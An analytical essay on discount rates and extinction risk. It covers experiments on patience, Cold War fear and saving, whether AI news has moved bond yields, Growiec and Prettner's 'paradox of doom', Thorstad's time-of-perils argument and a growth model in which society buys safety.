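In a typical experiment on patience, people choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2025) combined the results of many such experiments in *Individual discount rates*. The working-paper version estimates a mean discount rate of 33% a year, after correcting for a bias against publishing unintuitive results. At that rate, £100 received a year from now is worth about £75 today. Macroeconomic models usually assume rates of 1% to 5%.

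For extinction risk alone to explain the experimental figure, humanity would need to have a 25% chance of dying out each year, and could expect to last about four years. The Stern Review's hazard of 0.1% a year accounts for about 1/330 of the experimental figure and 1/50 of a 5% discount rate.

Most of the measured impatience must come from elsewhere. The experiments mostly measure how people discount money, and Ramsey's example of the loan implies that anyone who can borrow and lend at 5% should discount money at 5%, however impatient they are. People who take £100 now over £120 next year may be short of cash, doubt that the experimenter will pay, or favour whatever is immediate. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, estimate that people cut the value of any delayed sum by about 6%, and of other delayed rewards by 25%, on top of ordinary discounting.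 Someone who otherwise discounts at 5% a year but makes this 6% cut will appear to discount at 12% a year when the delay is a year, and at 126% a year when it is a month.

Matousek and colleagues also found that people tend to be less patient about health than about money. Extinction would end both, so the risk of it should add the same amount to both discount rates and cannot explain the difference.

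We can therefore learn almost nothing about fear of extinction from how impatient people are. A better test is whether people become less patient when they think they, or everyone, will die sooner.

### People who learn how long they may live

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, review research on how people respond to the risk of their own death, including two studies from Malawi. Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler compared places that received a new AIDS therapy at different times, and found that longer life expectancy led people to save more and spend more on education. But the therapy also made people healthier, so they may have saved more because they could earn more. Ciancio and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment that changed only people's beliefs. They gave accurate information to people who were too pessimistic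 about their chances of survival, who then invested more in farming and livestock.

Emily Oster and two co-authors studied Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to around 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In the United States, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle found that people who were pessimistic about their own survival saved less, after allowing for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and social background.

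The Malawian experiment is also evidence of how much people care about their heirs. Livestock can pass to one's children, so parents who cared about their children as much as themselves would have had little reason to invest more on learning that they would live longer. Participants did invest more, which suggests that most people care much less about their children than about themselves, as Cordoba's altruism estimate of 0.11 also implies.

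These studies involve large changes in life expectancy. For a twenty-year-old who would otherwise live to 80, an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year takes less than two years off life expectancy. The hazard would have to be about 1.5% a year to take off 20 years, as Huntington's disease does. If the response is proportional to the years lost, a hazard of 0.1% would produce only about a tenth of the response to Huntington's, even if people reacted to extinction risk exactly as they react to news about their own health.

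People may also react differently to a risk that the whole population shares. Chow and colleagues found little research on this, but they cite a study of Sri Lanka by Seema Jayachandran and Adriana Lleras-Muney. Deaths in childbirth there fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and years of education rose by 3% for each extra year of life expectancy. The change affected the whole population, but mothers had died one at a time, leaving their families and country behind. The study shows that people respond to a danger that threatens many of them, but not how they would respond to one that would leave no survivors.

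### Nuclear fear and saving in the Cold War

During the Cold War, many people believed that a catastrophe might kill most of the population. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, the economist Joel Slemrod (1986) argued that a greater threat shortens people's horizons and makes them less willing to postpone consumption, which might help to explain American saving. To test this, he added a measure of the perceived threat to a standard equation for the saving rate. The available measures included opinion polls and the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves closer to midnight when its editors think the danger has grown.

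Slemrod later compared 19 developed countries in the 1980s and, according to Chow and colleagues, found that those where more people feared nuclear war tended to save less. Both approaches are limited because many other things affect saving. Over several decades, inflation, taxes and the age of the population all changed along with the Doomsday Clock. And 19 countries are too few to separate the effect of fear from the effects of different pension systems and borrowing rules.

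According to the summary of a research grant on Grantome, a database of grants, Americans had exceptionally high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest personal saving rates among industrialised countries. This fits the hypothesis, but Americans also differed from other people in many other ways. The summary says earlier research supported the hypothesis "but not conclusively", and nobody had yet designed a survey specifically to test it.

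The grant paid for a survey by Russett and Slemrod (1992), reported in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, which used telephone interviews from April and October 1990 to compare individuals within one country. Chow and colleagues give the sample as 431 people. Those who reported more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be saving at all. Their saving had also changed less favourably, and they planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. The relationship held after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. Chow and colleagues' draft gives the opposite sign for these results, apparently by mistake.

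This is the most direct evidence that fear of a shared catastrophe goes with lower saving, but it does not establish that the fear was the cause. People who worry about war may also worry about their jobs or distrust banks, and researchers can adjust only for traits the survey measured. Also, Iraq invaded Kuwait and the United States entered a recession between the two rounds of interviews, and either event could have affected both fear and saving.

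The reaction also looks much smaller than the models predict. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or higher, a share that had fallen to 29% by 1989. A 50% chance over ten years corresponds to a hazard of 6.7% a year. If those people had expected such a war to kill everyone, they would have given utility in retirement thirty years away only one-eighth of the weight of utility today. In Dasgupta's simple economy, with a return of 5%, they should have been running down their savings. If half the country had done that, American saving would have collapsed, but it did not.

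Perhaps many respondents expected to survive a war. People who expect to survive have a reason to save more as well as a reason to save less, so the surveys would have measured the net effect of the two, and the correlation would understate how people react to the prospect of extinction. Or perhaps people do not act on the probabilities they give to pollsters. In that case, even the answers of the most certain respondents would tell us little about how people would behave if they were convinced. We cannot tell from the correlation between fear and saving which explanation is right.

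Financial markets provide a little more evidence. Finer, in a study cited by Chow and colleagues, found that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, share prices fell further for companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles. That difference reflects investors' fear of damage to particular places. It could not show fear of extinction, which would destroy every company. Burdekin and Siklos studied share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico and concluded that investors saw very little risk that the crisis would lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

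### Why advanced AI might raise interest rates

If enough people save less, interest rates should rise, because borrowers have to offer more to attract the savings that remain. Chow and colleagues apply this to two extreme possibilities, that AI raises economic growth to more than 30% a year and that it causes human extinction. Expecting either one should raise long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or if they may not be alive to spend their savings.

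Under the Ramsey rule, growth could have a large effect on the real interest rate. With a utility discount rate δ of 1%, growth of 1% and μ at 1, the interest rate is 2%, and if growth rises to 30%, it rises to 31%. Extinction risk enters through δ, so each percentage point of yearly hazard adds one point to the interest rate, however much people care about their children.

In January 2023, Chow and colleagues used this reasoning in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that because real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

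However, low interest rates are strong evidence only against confident predictions. In a 2022 survey, the median machine-learning researcher who replied gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. If every bond investor believed there was a 10% chance of extinction within thirty years, a bond that pays out in thirty years would be worth 10% less, because there would be a 10% chance that nobody was alive to collect the money. This would raise its annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points. A 10% chance of explosive growth would have nearly the same effect, since an extra pound would be worth very little to people that rich. With a 50% chance of either, the yield would rise by 2.3 points, which would be much easier to notice.

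Chow and colleagues' own statistics concern growth. They used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which give real rates directly, and professional economists' forecasts for 89 countries. In the inflation-linked data, a country whose expected growth was one percentage point higher had a real interest rate about 0.6 points higher. For changes over time, the average estimate was 0.53. Growth forecasts explained at most about a quarter of the variation in real rates, and often only about 1%. The 2023 draft left unfinished a test that used patent announcements to show that growth expectations cause the change in rates. For extinction, it relied on the studies of individual mortality and nuclear fear described above.

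Even the link between growth and interest rates may not hold for AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues acknowledge a related point by Philip Trammell, that new kinds of goods could keep extra money valuable even to very rich people. If AI brought treatments for ageing, for instance, people might save more to afford them. In that case, fast growth would not raise interest rates, but extinction risk still would.

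The gains might also go to only some people. In a model by Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result with a different model, in which households drive rates up by competing to build up wealth before the technology arrives. The predicted effect of AI on interest rates thus depends on who ends up owning its benefits.

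Markets may also misprice extinction risk even if some investors understand it. An investor who knows better than the market can normally make money by waiting until events prove them right. Someone who bets on extinction cannot, and profits only if other investors come to share their fear while there is still time to spend the winnings.

### What bond yields have done since 2020

Real interest rates have risen. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* that many estimates of the natural rate in the United States are about one percentage point higher than in 2020. The natural rate is the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. We would expect a rise of that size if investors had come to see a 1% yearly chance of extinction.

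Christensen and Rudebusch checked whether AI news could have caused the rise in the natural rate. They added up the changes in four daily estimates of the rate over the three days around each major AI model release. The totals were negative, between −0.23 and −0.35 points, but should have been positive if AI news had pushed the rate up. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve announcements for none of it. They call the increase a puzzle.

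The method would miss a belief that spread slowly, such as investors becoming convinced over several years that AI is dangerous. But the evidence does make it hard to attribute the rise to what people learned when new models came out.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term American government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether it mattered how impressive the model was, they used forecasts from the website Metaculus. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where forecasters moved their median date for general AI earlier, and hardly changed around the 13 where they moved it later.

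The simplest theory predicts that good news about AI will raise yields, so several economists have tried to explain why they fell instead. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, because the price of insurance against a default by the American government did not change much around the releases. Another possible explanation is that AI enriches people who save most of what they earn and put some of it into bonds. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

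Taken literally, the standard model allows a more surprising explanation, that each release made investors less afraid of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average fall in yields would correspond to a drop of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme event, either an existential disaster or an age of such plenty that money stops mattering. Over 30 releases, the drops add up to 2.93 points. Investors would have had to start out believing the yearly chance was at least 2.93%, and at that rate the chance of getting through a century without such an event is 5%. They would also have had to find faster progress in AI reassuring. Andrews and Farboodi see the size of these changes as a reason to look for other explanations.

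They also tested whether a change in the probability of extinction could fully explain how bond prices moved around the AI releases. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should change the prices of two such bonds that pay out in the same year by the same proportion. But the price of ordinary bonds rose relative to that of protected ones. Something else must have changed too, and one candidate is lower expected long-run inflation.

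Fear of extinction could still have risen during these years without visibly changing yields, because other effects of the same news could have outweighed it. In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not yet reflect the growth Silicon Valley expects. Extinction risk is harder to detect in interest rates than expected growth, because the probabilities most people give for it imply a much smaller change in yields.

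## Whether a higher risk weakens the case for preventing extinction

If people save less when they think humanity may not last, they might also spend less on making it last. Growiec and Prettner think they would, and call this the paradox of doom. Their argument goes like this:

1. People who come to believe that extinction is more likely discount future utility at a higher rate.
2. The higher the discount rate, the less a later benefit is worth today.
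3. The benefits of preventing extinction come later.
4. So people who think extinction is more likely will pay less to prevent it.

Growiec and Prettner add that a society facing a growing risk of extinction becomes more impatient and does less to reduce the risk, which makes extinction even more likely. They see this as one reason why the world spends so little on preventing pandemics or making AI safe, and they suggest binding international agreements on carbon prices, AI and weapons to counteract this impatience.

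The first three steps are roughly right, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. An irrigation scheme delivers the same amount of water whether the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1% or 1%, so a higher risk only makes it less valuable. With prevention, a higher risk also means there is more risk to remove, so whether people should pay more or less for prevention depends on which effect is larger.

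### What the discount rate leaves out

Suppose a dynasty of constant size gets one unit of utility a year and faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. If it survives this year, it can expect another 1,000 units. Astronomers then find an asteroid with a 10% chance of killing everyone this year. Every later year now counts for a tenth less, so the dynasty should be less willing to invest in irrigation and forestry. But the value of a rocket that is sure to deflect the asteroid has risen from nothing to 100 units.

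The rocket's value is the cut in the hazard, 10%, multiplied by the continuation value, which is the expected value of everything that follows if humanity survives the present period. The discount rate affects only the continuation value, and the asteroid leaves that at 1,000 units because the danger will be over by next year. A discount factor is suitable for valuing a project that changes how much people will have in some future year, but it can't value one that changes the chance that there will be any people that year.

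Saving and prevention also differ in that saving depends on marginal utility, meaning how much an extra sack of grain adds, while prevention depends on how much better it is to exist than not to exist. Suppose two communities each live on one sack per person a year. In the first, a year of life is worth 5 units of utility more than no life. In the second, it is worth no more than no life, although an extra sack adds just as much. At any given level of extinction risk, the two communities should make identical decisions about storing grain, but only the first has any reason to pay for the rocket.

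Impatience even reduces the utility people lose for each pound of consumption they give up to pay for prevention. In Dasgupta's simple economy, a rise in the hazard from 0.1% to 1% cuts the best saving rate from 65% to 53% of output, so people consume about a third more now. With μ at 1.5, an extra pound of consumption then adds 36% less utility than before.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to their paradox. If people believed that a particular intervention would lower the risk, they could approve it and at the same time revise their estimate of the risk back down. Their examples are a pause in the development of dangerous AI and some kinds of safety research. But this exception covers nearly everything that anyone would call prevention, because people pay for prevention only if they think it will lower the risk. They don't have to be sure that it will work. A rocket with a 30% chance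 of working is worth 30 units to the dynasty.

Part of the paradox survives because the continuation value, meaning the value of getting through this danger, is lower if humanity will face more dangers afterwards.

### What it is worth to survive a century

Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski made a simple model of this, and Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended it. In the model, each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. The risk of extinction is r in every century, and every existential catastrophe kills everyone. The future is then worth

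v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If each century is worth v provided humanity reaches the end of it, and the risk of extinction is r per century, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. This is 4v if the risk is 20% a century and 999v if it is 0.1%. If humanity survives this century, it gains v and can still expect v(1 − r)/r from later centuries, for a total of v/r. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk is therefore worth a hundredth of v/r.

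| Risk per century | Value of the future | Cut this century's risk by a tenth | Cut this century's risk by one percentage point | Cut every century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 0.1v | 0.05v | 0.56v |
| 10% | 9v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 1.1v |
| 2% | 49v | 0.1v | 0.5v | 5.6v |

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v at any level of risk. A tenth of 20% is ten times as many percentage points as a tenth of 2%, but the future those points protect is worth only a tenth as much. The two effects cancel exactly, so someone who raises their estimate of r has no reason to value such a cut more or less. A cut of one percentage point, however, is worth only a tenth as much at 20% as at 2%, in line with the paradox.

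Which column matters depends on how much risk a given amount of money can remove. Removing one percentage point eliminates a twentieth of a 20% risk but half of a 2% risk, which is probably much harder. If a safety programme usually removes the same proportion of the risk, whatever its size, the column for a one-tenth reduction is the better guide and the paradox disappears.

The model also limits how much any action confined to this century can be worth. Removing all of this century's risk is worth v, and removing all the risk for the next five centuries is worth 5v. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his paper, Thorstad gives the example of cutting this century's risk by a trillionth. That would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, or about ten months of one person's life if the population is 8.2 billion. He suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may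 be worth more.

He disputes the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more important than other good causes, which is about how important prevention is. Growiec and Prettner's claim is about whether prevention becomes more or less important as the risk rises. If the value of each century grows over time, prevention is worth more at every level of risk, but even a proportional cut in risk is worth less to people who think the risk is high. For example, if a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 5v at 2%. If it grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5v at 20% and 495v at 2%.

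When Thorstad posted a version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that value would more likely shoot up and then level off, perhaps at a billion times its present level, as people came to use much more of the sun's energy. If every century after this one were worth a billion v, removing one point of a permanent 20% risk would be worth 40 million v. That is astronomical, though still less than the same point would be worth at 2%. Thorstad replied that he hadn't considered growth of this kind. His paper does give reasons to doubt very fast growth, such as forecasts that the world's population will shrink.

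### Dangers that pass and dangers that last

If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, surviving this century is worth 1,000v. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 10v, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. Cutting it by a tenth is worth 20v at 20% but only 2v at 2%. A higher risk this century therefore strengthens the case for prevention, as it did with the asteroid.

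Thorstad compares two situations to show why the length of the danger matters. In one, you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and will probably have a long and happy life if you survive it. In the other, you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming year. Someone facing the dangerous weekend should spend a lot on staying alive. Someone facing the dangerous year has practically no chance of surviving, and might as well enjoy the days they have.

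Humanity could be anywhere between these two. The table shows what prevention is worth if a high risk lasts for a given number of centuries, including this one, and then drops to 0.1%.

| How long the high risk lasts | Cut by a tenth, if risk is 10% | Cut by a tenth, if risk is 20% | Cut by one point, if risk is 10% | Cut by one point, if risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One century | 10v | 20v | 10v | 10v |
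| Five centuries | 6.6v | 8.3v | 6.6v | 4.1v |
| Ten centuries | 3.9v | 2.8v | 3.9v | 1.4v |
| For ever | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.05v |

If the risk of extinction is r per century for N centuries and later safety is worth a great deal, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion is nearly proportional to r(1 − r)^(N − 1), which is the amount of risk there is to remove multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries. This is largest when r is 1/N. So if the danger will last five centuries, people should care more about such a cut as their estimate of the risk rises towards 20% a century, and less as it rises further. If the danger will last ten centuries, the turning point is 10%.

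The effect is clearest when the bad news is only about later centuries. Suppose the risk is 2% this century, and people learn that it will be 20% instead of 2% in every century after that. This century's risk is unchanged, but the value of cutting it by one percentage point falls from 0.5v to 0.05v, so the paradox of doom is true of this society.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, uses a distinction from Owen Cotton-Barratt that helps to sort real dangers into these cases. A state risk, such as nuclear war, continues for as long as people live with its cause, so it adds up over time. A transition risk comes from a change that humanity goes through once. For example, the arrival of an AI much more capable than people might kill everyone, but if it doesn't, that danger may be over. People who become more worried about a transition have more reason to spend money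 on getting through it. If they become more worried about a state risk that will never end, they have less reason to pay for each percentage point they can remove this century, and no more reason to pay for a proportional cut.

Permanent dangers also make lasting interventions more attractive. If the risk is 20% per century, a treaty that cut it by a tenth in every century would be worth 0.56v, over five times as much as the same cut in this century alone, though still far less than the 5.6v it would be worth at 2%. The gain rises steeply with the size of the cut. Cutting a 20% risk by 90% in every century would be worth 45v, and cutting it to 0.1% for good, which would turn a permanent danger into a temporary one, would be worth 995v.

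Something like Growiec and Prettner's vicious circle can arise here, because the value of acting now depends on what later generations do. At a risk of 20%, halving this century's risk is worth 0.5v if later centuries stay at 20%, and 1v if they halve their risk too. A generation that expects its successors to do nothing therefore has half as much reason to act as one that expects them to halve their risk. Agreements that bind later generations would help even if nobody became more impatient.

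### Dangers that a policy cannot touch

Most projects deal with one danger and leave the rest alone. Call the risk that a project addresses p and the background risk, which it doesn't change, b. If both are permanent, cutting p by a tenth this century is worth about

0.1v × p/(p + b)

so the value depends on what share of the total risk the project addresses. If engineered diseases pose a risk of 1% a century and there is no other danger, cutting that risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v. If other dangers add another 19 points, it is worth 0.005v, or a twentieth as much.

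If people become more afraid of engineered diseases (a rise in p), they should therefore pay more for a given proportional cut in that risk, even if the danger is permanent, but they should pay less for it if they become more afraid of everything else (a rise in b). The paradox of doom holds for background risk, which Growiec and Prettner's M combines with the risk that a project could remove.

Ignoring background risk can distort estimates of what prevention is worth. According to the forum post *Summary*, Thorstad's paper *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* applies this criticism to a well-known cost-effectiveness estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which valued a 1% cut in the risk of extinction from biological causes without including any other risk. Adding the background risk that many people in the field believe in, 15% to 20% a century or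 more, makes the work look much less cost-effective. If the project also lowers the risk only in the near future, its estimated cost-effectiveness falls below that of the best global health charities, which can save a year of life for about $100.

The size of the correction depends on whether the background risk will last. Ord puts all natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 a century. If there were no other danger, halving that risk this century would be worth 0.5v. If other dangers add a risk of one in six in every century, the same reduction is worth about 0.00025v, 2,000 times less. But if they add one in six in this century only, it is still worth about 0.42v, because there is a five in six chance that humanity survives them and gets the full benefit.

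This matters in a dispute that began when Mathers (2025) asked, in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, how defenders of prevention had replied. The economist Philip Trammell pointed to an argument by Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill that funding the watch for asteroids does more than twice as much good in the long run as the best short-term charity, even if the future is given a fairly low value. Another commenter objected that a high near-term risk from AI would weaken even this case. The figures above suggest that it would weaken the case severely if the risk persists, but hardly at all if the risk is temporary.

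Someone who cares only about themselves also faces the background risk of dying individually. Suppose that risk is 1.2% a year, and the person can pay to cut this year's extinction risk by a tenth. If extinction risk is 0.1% a year, the cut is worth about 2.8 days of their present utility. If it is 1%, the cut is worth about 16 days. A dynasty of constant size would value the cut at 36.5 days in both cases. So a higher extinction risk gives the selfish person much more reason to pay for a proportional cut, though never as much as the dynasty has.

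The paradox is also a poor explanation of why governments neglect extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner observe that politicians behave as if M were about zero, because people dismiss dangers that have never materialised. Someone who believes M is zero does not become impatient because of it, and won't pay for prevention because they see nothing to prevent. If they came to accept a permanent risk of any size, the value they place on cutting this century's risk by a tenth would rise from nothing to 0.1v. Growiec and Prettner worry that acknowledging the risk may be counterproductive, but in this model that can happen only to people who already accept some risk and then raise their estimate.

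### Thorstad's case against a time of perils

The case for prevention is strongest if the risk is high now and will soon be low. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils". He thought that civilisations suddenly acquire the power to destroy themselves, and that those that learn to control it pass into safety. Thorstad accepts that a time of perils could make prevention enormously valuable, but thinks there is little reason to believe we are in one. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and there will be more of it in future, so their own reasoning seems to imply that the risk will rise.

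Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad objects that they don't explain how this would happen, or how it would cut the risk by as much as they need, which is a factor of 200 if it has to fall from 20% to 0.1%. As a test case, he considers a united humanity. Each country has too little reason to prevent extinction because it counts only the loss to its own people, so a united humanity would care more. He estimates that this would raise the importance of prevention at most twentyfold, because he says many countries have at least 5% of the world's population. But only India and China do. For the United States the factor is about 24, and for Britain about 120. His conclusion also assumes that risk falls in proportion to how much people care, which needn't be true. A government that cared twenty times as much about asteroids might pay for the one telescope that finds the dangerous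 one, and so cut the risk by more than a factor of 20.

Others hope that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everybody. Thorstad agrees that this would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But those make up a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate of the total risk, and a hostile AI or a deadly engineered virus could probably reach Mars as well. Distances of many light years might give some protection, but people will not spread that far for thousands of years, and Thorstad's weekend comparison shows that little is left to protect after a period of danger that long.

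One of the arguments he rates most highly, which economists have worked out in growth models, is that richer societies will choose to buy more safety. He doubts it partly because safety technology can also be dangerous. He cites Ord's view that research into deflecting asteroids would be a bad idea, because people could use the same technology to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

The largest gap in Thorstad's case is that it leaves out AI, the route to safety that many of his critics have in mind. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility of AI ending the time of perils, for example by putting one decision-maker in charge of managing every other risk, because he thinks the question needs more space than a paper allows.

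### Replies to Thorstad

In a 2022 comment that is now part of the EA Forum's *Time of perils* page, Carl Shulman called it quite likely that the rate of extinction will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The reasons listed there include wealth and technology that protect people from every natural disaster, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation everywhere. They also include well-behaved AI systems, which could block badly behaved ones and enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Enforcing a ban for that long would need a great deal to go right, since a system able to enforce a good policy for a billion years could also enforce a terrible one.

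Some replies concern what we should expect before looking at any particular technology. If the risk had always been 20% a century, the chance of surviving the 6,000 years of civilisation would have been about one in 650,000, so people who think the risk is that high now must think it has risen. One commenter on Thorstad's post argued that this rise is the surprising part, and that once we accept it, a return to low risk is no stranger than a risk that stays high. Many dangers to individual people are temporary, such as a gunshot that misses or an infection that clears up, whereas hardly anyone repeatedly faces a one in four chance of death.

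Another commenter answered that the risk might just as well swing up and down or wander at random, and the first conceded that leaving this out was a fairly large mistake. Comparing humanity to people who have recovered is also a problem, because anyone who has survived a long run of dangers was probably in less danger than it seemed. Looking at survivors therefore makes a return to safety seem more common than it is. Neither commenter could make much progress on the question without examining the technologies that would decide it.

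A planner unsure whether the danger will pass has to average the value of prevention over both possibilities. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, with a 95% chance that it will stay there forever and a 5% chance that it will then drop to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.55v, eleven times its value if the danger were certain to last. Even a half-percent chance of the drop would double the value. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a subjective estimate of a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has argued that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes would be enough to justify prevention.

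In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that if there is even a 0.01% chance that the future will hold 10^52 happy people, the expected number is still 10^48.

Thorstad answered both in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He thinks his critics assign probabilities without giving evidence. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as his example of a "time of carols" in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give that a probability below 10^(−100). The time of perils that supports the largest estimates combines several bold claims, including that the risk will fall at least ten-thousandfold within a few centuries and stay that low for a million or a billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need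 an average risk of under two in a million per century.

He also objects that his critics make this move repeatedly. They might accept that their population forecasts have only a one in 100 million chance of being right, because their case would still hold at those odds, and then accept a one in a billion chance for the time of perils. Together these concessions divide the value of prevention by 10^17, which is more than the advantage of 10^10 or 10^15 that he takes them to claim.

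Chappell replied that people start from different views about what is plausible, and that Thorstad can't treat his own as the default and demand extensive argument from everyone else. He finds it extremely overconfident to assume, as he takes Thorstad to do, that people could not possibly settle other star systems within two thousand years. Chappell has a point about starting positions, but Thorstad's arithmetic still matters to anyone who claims the stakes are astronomical, because the answer depends on whether a tiny probability is 10^(−5) or 10^(−15), and nobody has a good way to tell.

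The paradox of doom doesn't depend on such numbers. If the risk fell only from 20% to 2% after this century, a one-point cut now would be worth 0.5v, compared with 0.05v if the risk stayed at 20%. People who raised their estimate of this century's risk would then have more reason to pay for a proportional cut. This only requires the present century to be more dangerous than later ones.

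## Growth models in which society chooses its own risk

So far this report has treated the extinction hazard, M, as a risk that people face and might pay to reduce. But people create most of that risk through the technologies they adopt, and how much they spend on making those technologies safe depends partly on how rich they are. Some growth models include these choices. Because M is part of the effective discount rate, the discount rate in these models depends partly on policy.

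### A society that can buy safety

The fullest model of this kind comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Let A be the most that each person could consume with the technology of the day, and x the share of it that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning technologies that are productive but dangerous. Consumption is C = A × x, and the yearly hazard is

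M = k × A^α × x^β

where k, α and β are constants. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology therefore doubles the hazard if x stays the same, and halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter. If technology doubles and people keep their consumption where it was, the hazard halves.

The model assumes that β is larger than α. Otherwise the hazard would not fall even if society put every gain from new technology into safety, and extinction would be certain unless consumption fell to zero. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner warned that a catastrophe might be impossible to avert if the risk grows fast enough with the size of the economy. Nobody has measured α or β.

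A planner chooses x every year to maximise expected utility. The effective discount rate is ρ + M, where ρ consists of pure time preference and natural risks that no policy can change. Consuming 1% more this year adds 1% of C^(1−μ) to utility, but it also raises the hazard by β per cent, and with it the chance of losing the continuation value, V. On the best path the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

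M = C^(1−μ) / (βV)

If the gain is larger than the loss even when people consume everything, the planner spends nothing on safety.

The formula shows why a richer society gives up more for safety. If μ is 1.5, people with four times the consumption lose half as much utility when they give up 1% of it. A year of life is also worth more to them. In the simulation, it is worth about four years of consumption today, and it would be worth ten if people consumed four times as much.

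### How risk rises and then falls

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and technology grows at 2% a year. At first people are too poor to give up consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology from 0.02% a year to 0.1% today. It peaks at just under 0.2% in about 25 years, when safety spending begins. In the long run, consumption grows at only 0.8% a year because an ever larger share of output goes to safety, and the hazard falls at a rate of 0.4% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries grow.

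On this path, humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself from today onwards. This figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because the constants were chosen to make today's hazard match the Stern Review's 0.1% and to put the peak about a century after 1949. Oddly, nobody in the model spends anything on safety until the risk is about to fall. A different hazard function for x near 1 would let spending start earlier without changing the long run.

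The curve gives an economic reason to expect a time of perils, but only if μ is above 1. In that case utility has a ceiling, so V levels off while C^(1−μ) keeps shrinking, and the hazard falls fast enough for its sum over all years to stay finite. If μ is exactly 1, V keeps growing steadily and the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all years is infinite, so extinction is eventually certain. If μ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. Most estimates of μ are above 1, but they come from people's choices about money and work, which may be a poor guide to how much a society would pay to survive.

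### What the discount rate changes

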